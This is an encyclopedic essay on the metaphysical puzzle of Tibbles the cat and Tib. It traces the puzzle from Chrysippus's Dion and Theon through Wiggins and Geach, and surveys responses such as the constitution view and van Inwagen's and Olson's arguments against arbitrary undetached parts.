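# Tibbles the Cat: A Puzzle about Material Constitution and Coinciding Objects

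## The puzzle of Tibbles and Tib, and where it came from

Tibbles the cat is the standard example in a metaphysical puzzle about material objects, their parts, and what they can survive. Tibbles loses his tail and lives, but a few assumptions that almost everyone makes about cats, parts and places lead from this ordinary event to a contradiction. Philosophers have used the case to test theories of identity since the late 1960s. The Stoics argued over a version about a man's foot more than two thousand years ago.

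The English philosopher David Wiggins published the story in *On Being in the Same Place at the Same Time* (1968). At a time t1, Tibbles is on the mat with his tail intact. Somebody gives the name Tib to the part of him that includes everything except his tail. At t2, Tibbles loses the tail. From t3 onwards, a tailless cat sits on the mat, and Wiggins asks whether there is one cat there or two.

If Tibbles weighs 4.0 kg at t1 and his tail weighs 0.1 kg, Tib weighs 3.9 kg. Tibbles still exists at t3, because cats survive the loss of a tail. Tib is there too, with all the matter it had before. "In a way nothing happened to him at all," Wiggins writes of Tib. But scales under the mat would show 3.9 kg, not the 7.8 kg one might expect from two things of that weight. The same puzzle arises for inanimate objects, such as the cup that loses its handle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's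 *Identity Over Time* (2005).

### Identity and the six premises

The word "same" can mean qualitatively or numerically identical, and the puzzle is only about numerical identity. Two kittens from one litter that look exactly the same are qualitatively identical, but they are still two kittens. Numerical identity holds when there is one thing and not two, as when the cat on the mat today is the cat who sat there yesterday. Tibbles may look quite different after a hard winter and still be numerically the same cat.

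The main principle governing identity is Leibniz's Law: if x and y are identical, whatever is true of x is true of y. In symbols, if x = y, then Fx if and only if Fy, for every property F. People mostly use the law to show that x and y are not identical. For example, if the burglar is left-handed and the suspect is not, the suspect is not the burglar.

The law seems to rule out change, since Tibbles weighs 4.0 kg at t1 and 3.9 kg at t3, and nothing can weigh both. One of the two most popular replies is to make the time part of the property, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002). A single cat can have both the property of weighing 4.0 kg at t1 and the property of weighing 3.9 kg at t3.

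Leibniz's Law also implies that identity is transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. By the law, since a is b, everything true of b is also true of a, including being identical with c.

The contradiction needs six premises:

- **Existence premise:** at t1 there is such a thing as Tib.
- **Difference premise:** at t1 Tib is not Tibbles, since only Tibbles has the tail as a part.
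- **Cat's survival:** Tibbles still exists at t3.
- **Part's survival:** Tib still exists at t3, having lost nothing.
- **One thing to a place:** two material things cannot occupy exactly the same place at the same time.
- **Permanence of identity:** identity is a single absolute relation, and things identical at one time are never distinct at another.

The derivation runs as follows.

1. At t1 there is such a thing as Tib, and it is not Tibbles (Existence premise, Difference premise).
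2. At t3 both of them still exist (Cat's survival, Part's survival).
3. Tibbles no longer has a tail at t3, so he reaches exactly as far as Tib does. They fill one place.
4. Two material things cannot do that, so at t3 Tib and Tibbles are identical (One thing to a place).
5. Things identical at t3 were not distinct earlier, so at t1 Tib was Tibbles (Permanence of identity).
6. That contradicts step 1.

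Achille Varzi (2013), in *Undetached Parts and Disconnected Wholes*, derives the same contradiction from four propositions, where t is the time before the accident and t′ the time after it: (1) Tib at t is not Tibbles at t; (2) Tib at t is Tib at t′; (3) Tibbles at t is Tibbles at t′; and (4) Tibbles at t′ is Tib at t′. By transitivity, (2), (3) and (4) imply that Tib at t is Tibbles at t, which contradicts (1). This version is easier to remember, but the longer one makes explicit two assumptions that Varzi's propositions leave implicit: that Tib exists at t, and that sharing a place is a reason for calling Tib and Tibbles one thing at t′.

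The reasoning is valid, so avoiding the contradiction means giving up a premise, and there is good reason to accept each one. The case for the Existence premise is that all 3.9 kg of Tib's matter is on the mat at t1, where one can point to it or stroke it. If the tail exists while still attached, it is also hard to see why the rest of the cat should not. Peter van Inwagen and other philosophers who deny that there are arbitrary undetached parts still reject the premise.

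The Difference premise follows from Leibniz's Law, since Tibbles weighs 4.0 kg at t1 and Tib weighs 3.9 kg. Hardly anyone rejects the premise outright, though believers in relative identity come close, since they can say that Tib and Tibbles are the same cat at t1 but different lumps of tissue.

Everyday life supports Cat's survival, since an owner whose cat loses its tail at the vet's takes home the cat she brought in. Mereological essentialists, most famously Roderick Chisholm, hold that strictly speaking she does not. Part's survival seems at least as safe, because the knife passes along Tib's edge and removes nothing from Tib. Varzi points out that if Tib perishes, a thing can cease to exist because of what happens to something next to it. Michael Burke accepted that consequence when he revived the Stoic answer in the 1990s.

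Scales register the weight of only one cat, and material things generally push one another out of the way. Both observations support the premise that two things cannot occupy the same place at the same time. Philosophers who say that Tib constitutes Tibbles at t3 without being identical to him reject this premise, as do those who say that the two share a temporal part.

Leibniz's Law also supports the permanence of identity. At t3, it is true of Tibbles, but not of Tib, that he weighed 4.0 kg at t1. If they were identical at t3, this would have to be true of both or of neither. Defenders of temporary identity and of relative identity reject the premise, so they must explain how facts about the past fit with Leibniz's Law.

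By Varzi's count of the literature, the most popular response is to deny that Tib and Tibbles are identical after the accident. Denying that Tib survives is unpopular, though it is the oldest recorded answer.

### Dion and Theon

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, discussed a puzzle like this in *On the Growing Argument*. Only a short report of it survives, in section 48 of *On the Eternity of the World* by Philo of Alexandria, who recounted the puzzle in order to attack it. *Chrysippus' Puzzle About Identity* (Bowin 2002) gives the passage in full. One individual, Dion, is thought of as having all his limbs, and another, Theon, as lacking one foot. One of Dion's feet is then cut off, and the question is which of them has perished. Chrysippus answers that it is Theon.

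He relies on a Stoic principle that two "peculiarly qualified individuals" cannot occupy the same matter. The Stoics used this phrase for a thing whose identity depends on a distinctive quality of its own, and not just on its matter. Having lost the foot, Dion has "collapsed into the defective substance of Theon", so both cannot survive. Philo thought this was the talk of a paradox-monger. He asked how Theon could have perished when nothing had been cut off him, while Dion, who had lost a foot, lived on.

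Dion corresponds to Tibbles and Theon to Tib. Chrysippus accepts that two things cannot share a place and that the whole man survives, but denies that the part, Theon, survives. Philo's objection is still the main argument that the part does survive.

The origin of the Growing Argument, which Chrysippus names in his title, helps explain why he wanted such a result. The argument began as a joke. In a scene by Epicharmus, a comic playwright of the fifth century BC, a debtor asks his creditor whether a number of pebbles is still the same number after someone adds one. It is not, and a yard-measure is not the same measure after someone cuts a piece off. Since men too are always growing or declining, the debtor concludes that the man who took out the loan no longer exists and that he himself owes nothing.

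The philosophers of Plato's Academy took up this argument in the third century BC, probably under Arcesilaus, and gave it its name. In Plutarch's account of their version, every body is constantly losing some matter and gaining more, and each loss or gain leaves a different quantity of matter. So what people call growth and decay is really the generation of one thing and the destruction of another. The argument assumes that a person's identity depends only on his matter. The Academics need not have believed this, since they practised suspending judgement. Bowin thinks they were setting the common opinion that matter determines who someone is against another common opinion, that people last through time.

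David Sedley argued in *The Stoic Criterion of Identity* (1982) that Chrysippus was reducing the Growing Argument to absurdity. If every gain in matter produces a new individual, the old individual is a part of the new one. The Academics must then accept that Theon, who is all of Dion except one foot, is an individual distinct from Dion. When the foot is removed, the remaining matter is exactly Theon's, so by the Academics' standard the survivor is Theon. But the survivor is grieving over a lost foot, which Theon never had, so the survivor must be Dion. Theon has therefore perished without losing any matter, which means that identity cannot depend on matter alone.

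Bowin accepts this account in outline but repairs two weak points. According to the Growing Argument, the old individual is destroyed when he grows, so it is not obvious why Theon should still exist inside Dion. Bowin returns to the example of the pebbles. If one is added to a set of eight, there are nine, but the original eight remain. Similarly, if a one-footed Theon miraculously grows a foot and changes in no other respect, we call the result Dion, but all of Theon's flesh is still present in one region of Dion. On the Academics' own premises, then, growth incorporates the old individual rather than destroying him, and their conclusion about generation and destruction does not follow.

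The other difficulty is that the Academics did not accept peculiarly qualified individuals. The Stoics had invented the notion as a defence against the Growing Argument, and Plutarch made fun of it. An argument meant to expose an inconsistency in the Academics' position cannot rest on a premise that only Stoics accept. Bowin answers that the argument needs only the simpler premise that no two individuals of any sort can share all their matter. Someone who treats matter as the test of identity is already committed to this premise, because the test would be useless if it could assign two identities to one collection of matter.

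This account is a reconstruction, because Philo does not say what the puzzle was for. The strongest evidence is the title of the book it came from. The Academics could also have replied that only a separate body counts as an individual, so Theon did not exist while the foot was still attached. This reply in effect denies the Existence premise. Bowin grants that it would have stopped Chrysippus, but observes that no surviving statement of the Growing Argument includes such a premise about separate bodies.

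### William of Sherwood and Geach's cat

Medieval logicians disagreed about growth and parts. Some twelfth-century followers of Peter Abelard, the Nominales, held that "nothing grows", because a whole with an added part is a different whole. The story of Tibbles, however, comes from another medieval puzzle. Wiggins says that the logician Peter Geach contrived it out of a discussion in William of Sherwood, a thirteenth-century English logician.

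Geach confirms the debt in a passage quoted in the blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006), where he says that he developed his paradox from one of William's sophisms, the logical puzzles on which medieval students practised. He does not say which one. The most likely candidate is a puzzle in William's *Syncategoremata* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Mereology* (2006) calls "the Many Men". Suppose Socrates has his whole body. All of him except one finger is smaller than Socrates, so it is not Socrates. But a human soul animates this part, just as a human soul animates the whole of him, so it seems to be a second man. Leaving out a different bit gives a third man, and so on without any clear limit.

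William replied that we count human beings by counting souls. We may call Socrates-less-a-finger a man if we consider it as something that a human soul animates, but that soul is Socrates' own, so there is no second man. If we consider it as a part of Socrates' body, it is something other than Socrates, but it is not a man. We get extra men only by switching between these two ways of considering it.

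The surplus men in William's puzzle all exist at one time, and nobody loses a finger, so the question of survival does not arise. In Geach's story the tail comes off, which adds the question of what happens to the part and the whole afterwards and makes the story much closer to Chrysippus's puzzle than to William's. Wiggins does not mention Chrysippus, and in 1968 he had little reason to, because, as Bowin notes, scholars before Sedley took Dion and Theon to be two separate men, alike in everything except a foot. On that reading, the operation leaves two similar men in different places, and the case no longer resembles that of Tibbles and Tib.

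It is less clear than the usual citations suggest when Geach first published the Tibbles example. Reference works often cite his 1962 book *Reference and Generality*, but the passage people quote is on pages 215 and 216 of the third edition, *Reference and generality* (1980), the same pages David Lewis cites in *Many Almost One*. The 1980 version of the puzzle is also different. Tibbles keeps his tail and all his hair, and the puzzle arises from the thousand parts of him that each leave out a single hair.

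Wiggins's footnote suggests that the tail story had not been published earlier. He thanks Geach for permission to allude to "his formulation of this puzzle" but cites no book or article for it, although he gives page numbers for Russell and for himself. People ask for such permission when the work is unpublished. This does not prove that the 1962 edition left out the cat, but 1968 is the earliest date the evidence supports for the tail story.

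Geach and Wiggins also used the story for different purposes. According to the same footnote, Geach devised it as a challenge to Leibniz's Law. It could serve as one because at t3 we count a single cat, so Tib and Tibbles would seem to be the same cat, yet only Tibbles used to have a tail as a part. Wiggins meant to keep the law. He introduced the story at the end of an article about when two things can be in the same place, as a final test of his rule, and responded by denying that anyone at t1 could have picked out a cat without a tail.

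## Coincidence and constitution: whether two things can be in one place

Wiggins's 1968 paper is mostly about the premise, which he calls S, that two material things cannot occupy the same place at the same time. He begins by stating it more carefully. A man and his forearm are both inside the volume the man fills, but the forearm does not fill it, so they are not a counterexample. S therefore has to be the claim that two things cannot completely occupy exactly the same volume for exactly the same period.

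A wet sponge is a harder case, because the water seems to be everywhere the sponge is. The usual answer is that the water molecules lie between the sponge's molecules, so the two occupy different parts of the space. Wiggins doubts that this fully resolves the problem. He imagines the two mixed so thoroughly that no division, however fine, could separate them in space, though squeezing the sponge would still get the water out. The sponge and the water would be the same ones as before, and they would apparently have been in one place. He leaves this question open and turns to a case he thinks he can settle.

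### The tree and the sweater

A leafless tree and the aggregate of cellulose molecules that compose it fill the same volume. By Leibniz's Law, they are identical only if they can survive exactly the same changes.

If someone fells a tree and cuts it up without damaging a single molecule, the aggregate of its molecules survives but the tree does not. If someone prunes the tree and burns the clippings, only the tree survives, since the aggregate by definition consists of those particular molecules. So the tree and the aggregate are two things in exactly the same place.

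One could try to avoid this result by redefining the aggregate so that it gains and loses molecules whenever the tree does. Wiggins calls this "a boring trick". Anyone who got the rules for gaining and losing molecules exactly right would have described a tree without showing that a tree is identical with a quantity of stuff.

A footnote extends the argument to manufactured things. Mrs Jones unpicks her husband's old sweater, winds the wool into a ball and later crochets a pair of bed-socks from it. If the wool is identical with both the sweater and the bed-socks, then by transitivity the sweater is the bed-socks. But she crocheted the bed-socks, and not the sweater, out of a ball of wool that had once been a sweater. The wool also has to exist before she makes the socks, whereas the socks cannot.

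Wiggins accepts that the sweater is wool, but he holds that "is" has two meanings. In "the morning star is Venus" it expresses identity, while in "the sweater is wool" it expresses constitution, the relation of matter to the thing it makes up. He also holds that the tree and the aggregate of its molecules are two things made of the same matter. He denies that the tree is something "over and above" its molecules, because that phrase implies that the tree contains some further matter.

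The claim about the word "is" has had a mixed reception, even among philosophers who agree that the tree and its matter are distinct. Korman's annotated bibliography, *Material Constitution*, lists a paper by Bryan Pickel whose title denies that there is any such "is", and Korman himself argues that believers in constitution should not rely on it. The handout *Some remarks on Wiggins* (2001) adds that the distinction will not satisfy people who had the intuition that the statue is strictly identical with its clay. But the argument for two things depends on Leibniz's Law and on the different changes that a tree and its molecules can survive, not on this point of grammar.

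### No two things of the same kind

Wiggins replaces S with a weaker principle, S*, which only prohibits two things of the same kind from filling the same volume at once. A tree can therefore coincide with an aggregate of molecules, which is a different kind of thing, but not with another tree. John Locke had said much the same in the seventeenth century.

Wiggins uses "kind" to mean what a sortal, or "substance concept", picks out. "Material thing" is too broad, since it covers both a tree and its molecules. *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* (1967) contrasts "human being" with "boy" and "cabinet minister". "Human being" is a substance concept because it applies to a human being at every moment of his existence. "Boy" applies to him for only part of that time, so Wiggins calls it a phase sortal.

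He offers three grounds for S*. One is that we can map space only by identifying places by reference to the things in them, so if two things of the same kind are distinct, that must be enough to make their places distinct.

Another ground is the criterion that A is identical with B if they coincide under some substance concept, such as "tree". Once we know that this tree and that tree coincide as trees, we know that they are identical. This looks circular, because Wiggins requires things that coincide in this sense to share all their properties. Two trees in one place would meet that requirement only if they were one tree, which is what S* was supposed to establish. Wiggins himself mentions a difficulty about circularity in a footnote.

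Wiggins's remaining ground is S**, roughly the principle that a thing cannot fill the same place as something with which it shares no parts. Two such things in the same place could differ only in their properties, but no region can be red and green all over at once, or round and square. Wiggins describes S** as stronger than S*, but it does not cover things that share their matter. At t3, Tib and Tibbles share all their matter, so S** gives no reason to deny that there are two cats on the mat.

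Wiggins later expressed doubts about all three grounds in a postscript, according to *Some remarks on Wiggins*. Korman also describes two proposed counterexamples to S*. In Kit Fine's, someone writes two letters on opposite sides of one sheet of paper. In Giuseppe Spolaore's, someone rolls a large thin net into a rope and then weaves the rope into a small thick net. In each case, two things of the same kind seem to be in the same place. Both examples concern artefacts, so S* might still hold for animals, which is all Wiggins needs for Tibbles.

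### What Wiggins says about Tibbles

In the paper, S* makes the case difficult for Wiggins because it rules out two cats in one place. He therefore can't solve the puzzle by letting Tib and Tibbles coincide, and has to find something wrong with the way the story was set up. The teaching notes *Coincident Entities* instead present S* as something that he thinks helps to solve the puzzle.

Wiggins objects to the idea that at t1 there was a cat, Tib, without a tail as a part. He asks whether Tib has a tail in the ordinary sense of "have". Tib is joined to a tail just as cats with tails are joined to theirs, and if that is not enough for having a tail, Tibbles may not have one either. But an animal that has a tail loses a part of itself when someone cuts the tail off. So if Tib were a cat at t1, the tail would be one of Tib's parts, contrary to the story. Therefore there was no such cat. Wiggins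 allows that "certainly there was a cat-part" and that anyone could call it Tib, but naming it does not make it a second cat.

This removes the extra cat but doesn't solve the puzzle, because the claim that Tib is a cat is not among the six premises. If Tib is only part of a cat, each premise is just as plausible, and the contradiction still follows.

S* does not forbid this coincidence, because a cat and a cat-part are different kinds of thing. Wiggins could therefore treat Tib and Tibbles at t3 as he treats the wood and the tree, and reject the premise that only one thing can be in a place. The paper does not take this step and ends with a question for anyone who still believes in the extra cat: is Tib the same cat as Tibbles, or a different one?

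To take the step, he would need a reason for denying that Tib becomes a cat at t3, when it has a cat's shape and a beating heart and is no longer attached to a tail. The distinction between substance concepts and phase sortals provides one. If "cat" is a substance concept, anything that is ever a cat is a cat for as long as it exists. Tib was not a cat at t1, so it is not one at t3. But nothing in Tib's condition at t3 explains why it is not a cat. In a review of *Continuants*, the 2016 collection in which Wiggins reprinted the paper with a commentary, Noonan points out that Wiggins does not answer David Lewis's worry that such a part is "all too catlike" not to be a cat.

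Noonan also reports a restriction that makes the step harder. Wiggins says he meant to show only that a substance and an aggregate can share a place, and does not wish to claim that two substances of different kinds can. It is unclear whether Tib would be a substance or an aggregate. A cat constantly replaces its molecules, so if Tib is an aggregate of particular molecules, it will not last long and may not even survive from t1 to t3. If Tib can survive replacing its molecules, it is much more like a substance, and the restriction would exclude it.

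Wiggins returned to the example in *Sameness and Substance Renewed* (2001), a revision of his 1980 book *Sameness and Substance*. The index lists Tibbles and Tib at pages 173 to 176, which appear to belong to a section in whose heading Wiggins states that things cannot be "simply conceived into being", even when there is matter apparently ready for them. This continues the 1968 complaint about defining a cat into existence. If he applies the claim to cat-parts as well as cats, he is rejecting the Existence premise and does not need coincidence, but the heading alone does not show whether he does.

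### The constitution view

Other philosophers have accepted the kind of coincidence that Wiggins did not. In their view, Tib at t3 constitutes Tibbles without being identical to him. At t1, Tib was only a part of Tibbles and did not constitute a cat. Losing the tail changed how the two were related but destroyed neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* lists many defenders of the view that two things can be in one place, among them Judith Jarvis Thomson, Lynne Rudder Baker, Kit Fine and Kathrin Koslicki. Their usual example is a clay statue of David. The lump of clay existed on Monday, before the sculptor shaped it into the statue on Tuesday, and it could survive a squashing that would destroy the statue. Constitution, unlike identity, runs in only one direction, since the lump constitutes the statue but the statue does not constitute the lump.

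Defenders of the view disagree about whether coinciding things are parts of each other. Walters, in *Are The Statue and The Clay Mutual Parts?*, distinguishes three positions:

- **Mutual Parthood:** each is a part of the other. Thomson holds this view.
- **No Parthood:** neither is a part of the other. E. J. Lowe defended this view in 2003.
- **Constituting Parthood:** the matter is a part of the thing it constitutes, but not the other way round. Fine and Koslicki hold this view.

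The amputation is awkward for No Parthood. Everyone who believes in Tib agrees that it is a part of Tibbles at t1. Walters suggests that a part can stop being a part only if someone destroys it, destroys the whole, or removes it from the whole. The surgeon does none of these, so Tib should still be a part of Tibbles at t3.

Mutual Parthood also implies that Tibbles is a part of Tib at t3. Walters finds this unnatural, because a whole is made of its parts and nobody thinks that clay is made of a statue. He also describes a sculptor who replaces a statue's clay nose with an alabaster one. The statue survives, and so does the clay, now in two pieces. But the statue is now partly alabaster, so it cannot be a part of the clay. If it was a part before, it stopped being one merely because the sculptor replaced its nose, although nobody destroyed the statue or took it away.

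The argument for Mutual Parthood relies on Strong Supplementation, the principle that if x is neither a part of y nor identical to y, then x, or some part of x, does not overlap y. Two things overlap if they are identical or have a part in common. At t3, no portion of Tibbles lies outside Tib, so by this principle, Tibbles is either identical to Tib or a part of it. Defenders of constitution who want to avoid both results can reject the principle or say that Tibbles has an immaterial part, such as a form or structure, that Tib lacks.

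### Weight and shared parts

If Tib and Tibbles are two objects at t3, it seems the scales should register twice 3.9 kg, but they register only 3.9 kg. Lewis raised the corresponding objection about statues and their clay. The usual answer is that Tib and Tibbles share the same matter, and it is the matter that presses on the scales. Similarly, we don't calculate the weight of a wall by adding the weight of its bricks to the weight of its molecules. Walters's rule is that we add up the weights of parts that do not overlap.

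This answer is convincing, and most parties to the dispute need it anyway. At t1, Tibbles weighs 4.0 kg and Tib weighs 3.9 kg, but the scales show 4.0 kg, not 7.9 kg. Anyone who accepts that Tib exists before the accident must therefore already avoid counting its weight twice. The same point explains why coinciding things do not push each other out of the way as a person and a wall do.

Korman mentions a similar problem about minds, raised by Dean Zimmerman, which is that whatever coincides with a thinking being ought to think as well. If Tibbles is hungry at t3, then Tib, which has the same brain and empty stomach, should be hungry too. A defender of coincidence could say that they share their hunger as they share their weight. But then something other than a cat is hungry and purring on the mat, which makes it harder to answer Lewis's complaint that Tib is too catlike not to be a cat.

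Another objection is that shared matter cannot explain coincidence, because material things with exactly the same parts should be identical, just as sets with exactly the same members are. This principle about material things is called extensionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson rejects it, which means giving up classical mereology, the standard formal theory of parts and wholes.

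Baker denies that the two objects have the same parts. She says the statue of David has a nose, whereas the clay has only a portion of clay that constitutes a nose. This is plausible for clay but harder to apply to the cat, because Tib is everything in Tibbles except his tail and so has a nose, ears and whiskers. For Tib and Tibbles, the choice is between giving up extensionality and adding a part that is not material.

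### The grounding problem

At t3, Tib and Tibbles are made of the same atoms, but on the constitution view only one of them is a cat. They may also differ in what they can survive. If Tibbles now loses an ear, he survives, but on some accounts Tib does not. The grounding problem is to explain what makes them differ in these ways.

Defenders of coincidence usually appeal to kinds. They say that the statue cannot survive squashing because it is a statue, and the lump can because it is a lump. But this does not explain why two exact duplicates belong to different kinds. Baker answers that a statue is essentially related to an art world whose members admire and discuss it. The encyclopedia objects that this reverses the order of explanation, since people admire the thing as a statue because it already is one.

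History seems to distinguish a statue from its lump of clay when the lump existed first, but it cannot do so in a case Allan Gibbard described in 1975. An artist makes a clay figure of the giant Goliath in two halves. Joining the halves creates both the statue, which Gibbard calls Goliath, and a single lump of clay, which he calls Lumpl. A day later the artist shatters the figure, which destroys both at once. Lumpl and Goliath exist for exactly the same period, with the same shape, maker and audience throughout. Still, it seems that squashing the figure would have destroyed Goliath but not Lumpl.

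Gibbard concluded that in this case Lumpl and Goliath are identical, although they might not have been. *Coincident Entities* sets out Mark Johnston's argument against that conclusion. Suppose the artist had dissolved the statue's arms and lower legs in acid and replaced them with new clay. Goliath would have survived, but Lumpl would not. So even in the original story, Goliath could have survived such a repair and Lumpl could not, and by Leibniz's Law they are distinct. The argument works only if "could have survived such a repair" expresses the same property whichever name we use for the object. Lewis denied this because he thought the name "Goliath" brings with it a standard for what would count as the same object in other circumstances.

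If Johnston's argument succeeds, it shows that Lumpl and Goliath differ, but not what explains the difference. Among the answers Korman lists, Karen Bennett's is that nothing explains it. Iris Einheuser attributes it to how we conceptualise the objects, and Katherine Hawley to the different ways they are related to their parts. Fine and Koslicki can appeal to the form that the statue has and the lump lacks, but Alan Sidelle argues that this does not solve the problem either.

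Tib and Tibbles are easier for a defender of the constitution view to explain than Lumpl and Goliath, because they did not always coincide. At t1 Tibbles had a tail and Tib did not, so the defender can point to an earlier difference between them. This helps with the original puzzle but not with the constitution view in general, which must also account for things that coincide for as long as they exist.

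### How many things are on the mat?

If two things can be in one place, it is hard to say why there couldn't be more. The encyclopedia describes an "instatue", which coincides with a statue whenever the statue is indoors and stops existing when someone carries the statue outside. A "litstatue" exists only when the statue is in the light. Ernest Sosa called this multiplication of objects "the explosion of reality".

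The obvious reply is that there are statues and lumps but no instatues. *Some remarks on Wiggins* tests this reply by imagining a tribe that has no word for statues. They call a piece of clay a "statch" when it has the shape of Elvis, and when someone reshapes it to look like somebody else, they lament that the statch has been destroyed. A "flump" is clay with at least two limbs, and it perishes when someone rolls it into a ball. The tribe has the same kind of evidence for statches and flumps as we have for statues, so if we have good reason to believe in statues, they seem to have equally good reason to believe in statches and flumps.

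A defender of constitution could say that our concepts determine which things exist, but most defenders want statues to exist whatever anyone thinks. The alternative is to accept the instatues and flumps and say we ignore them because they do not interest us. Bennett, Stephen Yablo and John Hawthorne have explored such views. In a fitting comparison that Noonan quotes from Wiggins, the mesh of a net determines which fish we catch, but not which fish are in the sea. Likewise, if the tribe's concepts pick out different objects from ours, both sets of objects must have existed all along. Accepting so many objects is consistent, but it removes much of the common-sense appeal of a view that began with one tree and its wood.

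Carmichael, in *How to Solve the Puzzle of Dion and Theon*, reaches a similar conclusion without inventing odd kinds. Suppose you are about to grow an extra arm.

1. Once the arm has grown, there will be something that consists of all of you except the new arm, just as Tib is all of Tibbles except the tail.
2. Growing the arm did not create this thing. If cutting off a neighbour cannot destroy an object, attaching a neighbour cannot bring one into existence.
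3. So the thing existed before the arm grew. It filled exactly the place that you filled and shared all your matter, but it was not you, since you went on to gain an arm and it did not.
4. Whether you will grow an arm later makes no difference to which material objects exist now.
5. So something coincides with you now, whether or not you ever grow an arm.

Carmichael does not claim that this refutes the constitution view, but he suspects that many readers will want an alternative. His own is to deny that Theon and Tib ever existed.

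A defender of the constitution view can reply that the extra thing is no surprise, because the view already says that some matter coincides with you. But the thing in the argument has to last until the arm has grown, which may take months, and by then your body will have replaced much of its matter. So the thing cannot be an aggregate of particular molecules. It must live and grow as you do, and differ from you only in that it would never gain a new arm as a part. The argument also makes the grounding problem worse. If the arm never grows, you and this thing may coincide for your whole lives, like Lumpl and Goliath, and no earlier difference between you will explain why only one of you is a human being.

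To avoid this, a defender must reject step 2 or step 4. Rejecting step 4 makes what exists today depend on what grows tomorrow. Rejecting step 2 means attaching an arm can create an object that does not include the arm. That is hard to reconcile with the usual defence of Tib's survival, which is that removing a tail cannot destroy something that never included the tail.

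## Existence and survival: whether Tib and Tibbles are both there before and after

Those who find coincidence too strange can deny that two things ever occupy the same place at the same time, but they must then also deny that Tib and Tibbles are both on the mat at t3. They have to say either that Tib never existed or that one of the two ceased to exist when Tibbles lost the tail.

### Van Inwagen's case against Tib

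Belief in Tib usually rests on the Doctrine of Arbitrary Undetached Parts, a general view about parts that Peter van Inwagen named and stated in 1981 to attack it. According to the doctrine, if a material object fills a region, then for any smaller region inside it that an object could occupy, some material object fills exactly that smaller region. Knauff (2007), in *Abstract Objects and the Doctrine of Arbitrary Undetached Parts*, quotes van Inwagen's examples, which include the northern half of the Eiffel Tower and the middle two-thirds of a cigar.

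Van Inwagen derives the same contradiction about Descartes as the one about Tibbles, and uses the doctrine to support the Existence premise. While Descartes has both legs, the doctrine implies that there is also an object, which van Inwagen calls D-minus, consisting of all of Descartes except his left leg. Someone then detaches and annihilates the leg. By the same steps as before, Descartes and D-minus both survive and are now one thing, so they were one thing all along, even though they had different shapes before the leg was detached.

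Since that is absurd, van Inwagen rejects the doctrine. A believer could avoid this conclusion by holding that nothing survives the loss of a part unless it gains a new one, but van Inwagen thinks that people plainly can survive such a loss.

The argument assumes that distinct things cannot coincide, so it will not persuade a defender of the constitution view. Knauff objects instead that "Descartes" sometimes means a material body and sometimes an abstract object, the man, and that only the man survives the operation. This is hard to believe about a cat, since whatever survives the loss of the tail weighs 3.9 kg and sits on a mat. Parsons (2004) argues in *Dion, Theon, and DAUP* that van Inwagen's real target is a separate "Remainder Principle", which one can reject without rejecting the doctrine.

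If only some regions inside a cat contain an object, we need a way to tell which ones. Van Inwagen calls this the special composition question: under what conditions do some things compose something? In *Material Beings* (1990) he answers that they do so only when their activity constitutes a life. The particles in Tibbles compose a cat because together they carry on his life. Tails and mats have no lives of their own, so on this view they do not exist. Tibbles does have cells, since each cell is alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011), van Inwagen prefers this answer because it allows for his own existence as a physical thing while avoiding the problems of its rivals.

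Nihilists go further and hold that objects never compose anything. On their view, there are particles arranged catwise but no cats, so neither Tibbles nor Tib exists.

### Olson's argument from shared thoughts

In *Why I Have no Hands*, Eric Olson (1995) reaches van Inwagen's conclusion from a case in which nothing is actually cut off. He assumes that he is the only conscious being in his chair, that a thing cannot fail to be conscious merely because of what is next to it, and that if his hand exists, so does his "hand-complement", which is all of him except the hand. The hand-complement has his brain and sense organs, and if someone cut off the hand, what remained would certainly be conscious. So if the hand exists, the hand-complement is already conscious, and there are two conscious beings in the chair. This contradicts the first assumption, so Olson concludes that he has no hands.

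In the cat's case, this is Zimmerman's problem about coinciding minds, except that it arises at t1, when Tib is still only a part of Tibbles but would already share his hunger. The problem therefore doesn't depend on whether things can coincide, or on whether Tib would survive the cut.

Olson does not think that denying the existence of hands contradicts anything people ordinarily believe. When he ties his shoes he uses particles "arranged manually", and he suggests that ordinary remarks about hands require nothing more. His opponents can reinterpret his own premise in a similar way, by saying that when we count the people in a chair, we count those who share a brain as one. "He was home alone" is then true however many overlapping thinkers were at home. Olson grants that this is consistent, and says that everyone must choose between "too many people or not enough hands". He prefers to deny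 that there are hands, because if a vast number of thinkers share your brain, you have no way of knowing which of them you are. He admits that this preference may be a personal prejudice.

### Keeping the tail without Tib

Carmichael thinks nobody has to make this choice. On his view, Dion has feet but no foot-complement (all of him except a foot). Likewise, Tibbles has a tail, but Tib never existed. The obvious objection is that this is arbitrary. Olson points out that the Latin *manus* and the Greek *cheir*, which dictionaries translate as "hand", included eight or ten inches of forearm. This difference in vocabulary does not mean the Romans disagreed with us about which objects exist, so it is risky to infer which objects exist from the words we have.

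Carmichael replies that the arguments against Tib show a difference between Tib and the tail. Tibbles can survive losing everything that is not part of Tib, so Tib, if it exists, could come to coincide with him. The tail could not, because Tibbles cannot survive as a tail. The tail also has no brain, so it could not share his thoughts.

Van Inwagen could repeat the puzzle with a foot and the part of it that includes everything but the big toe, which Carmichael calls Toeless. If the toe were amputated, the foot would coincide with Toeless, so they could not both be there afterward, and neither has a life of its own to settle which one would be. Carmichael answers that Toeless is so arbitrary that if it existed, objects would fill every other region of the foot too. Toeless could then never lose a part without coinciding with one of them. A foot, by contrast, survives having its toenails clipped.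 If the foot and Toeless were both composite objects, they would be composite for different reasons, so he thinks it is not arbitrary to accept one and reject the other.

This shows that feet and Toeless would be different sorts of thing, but it doesn't explain why things like feet exist. Carmichael admits that he has no full answer to the special composition question. He thinks this matters little, since people can reasonably believe in chairs without being able to define "chair". This seems a fair defence of believing in tails, but van Inwagen's theory is still more informative.

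Even if Tib does not exist, there seem to be 3.9 kg of cat tissue on the mat at t1, and one might say that this tissue is Tib. Carmichael replies that "the tissue" is grammatically singular but refers to many pieces of tissue, which together weigh 3.9 kg and need not make up any further object.

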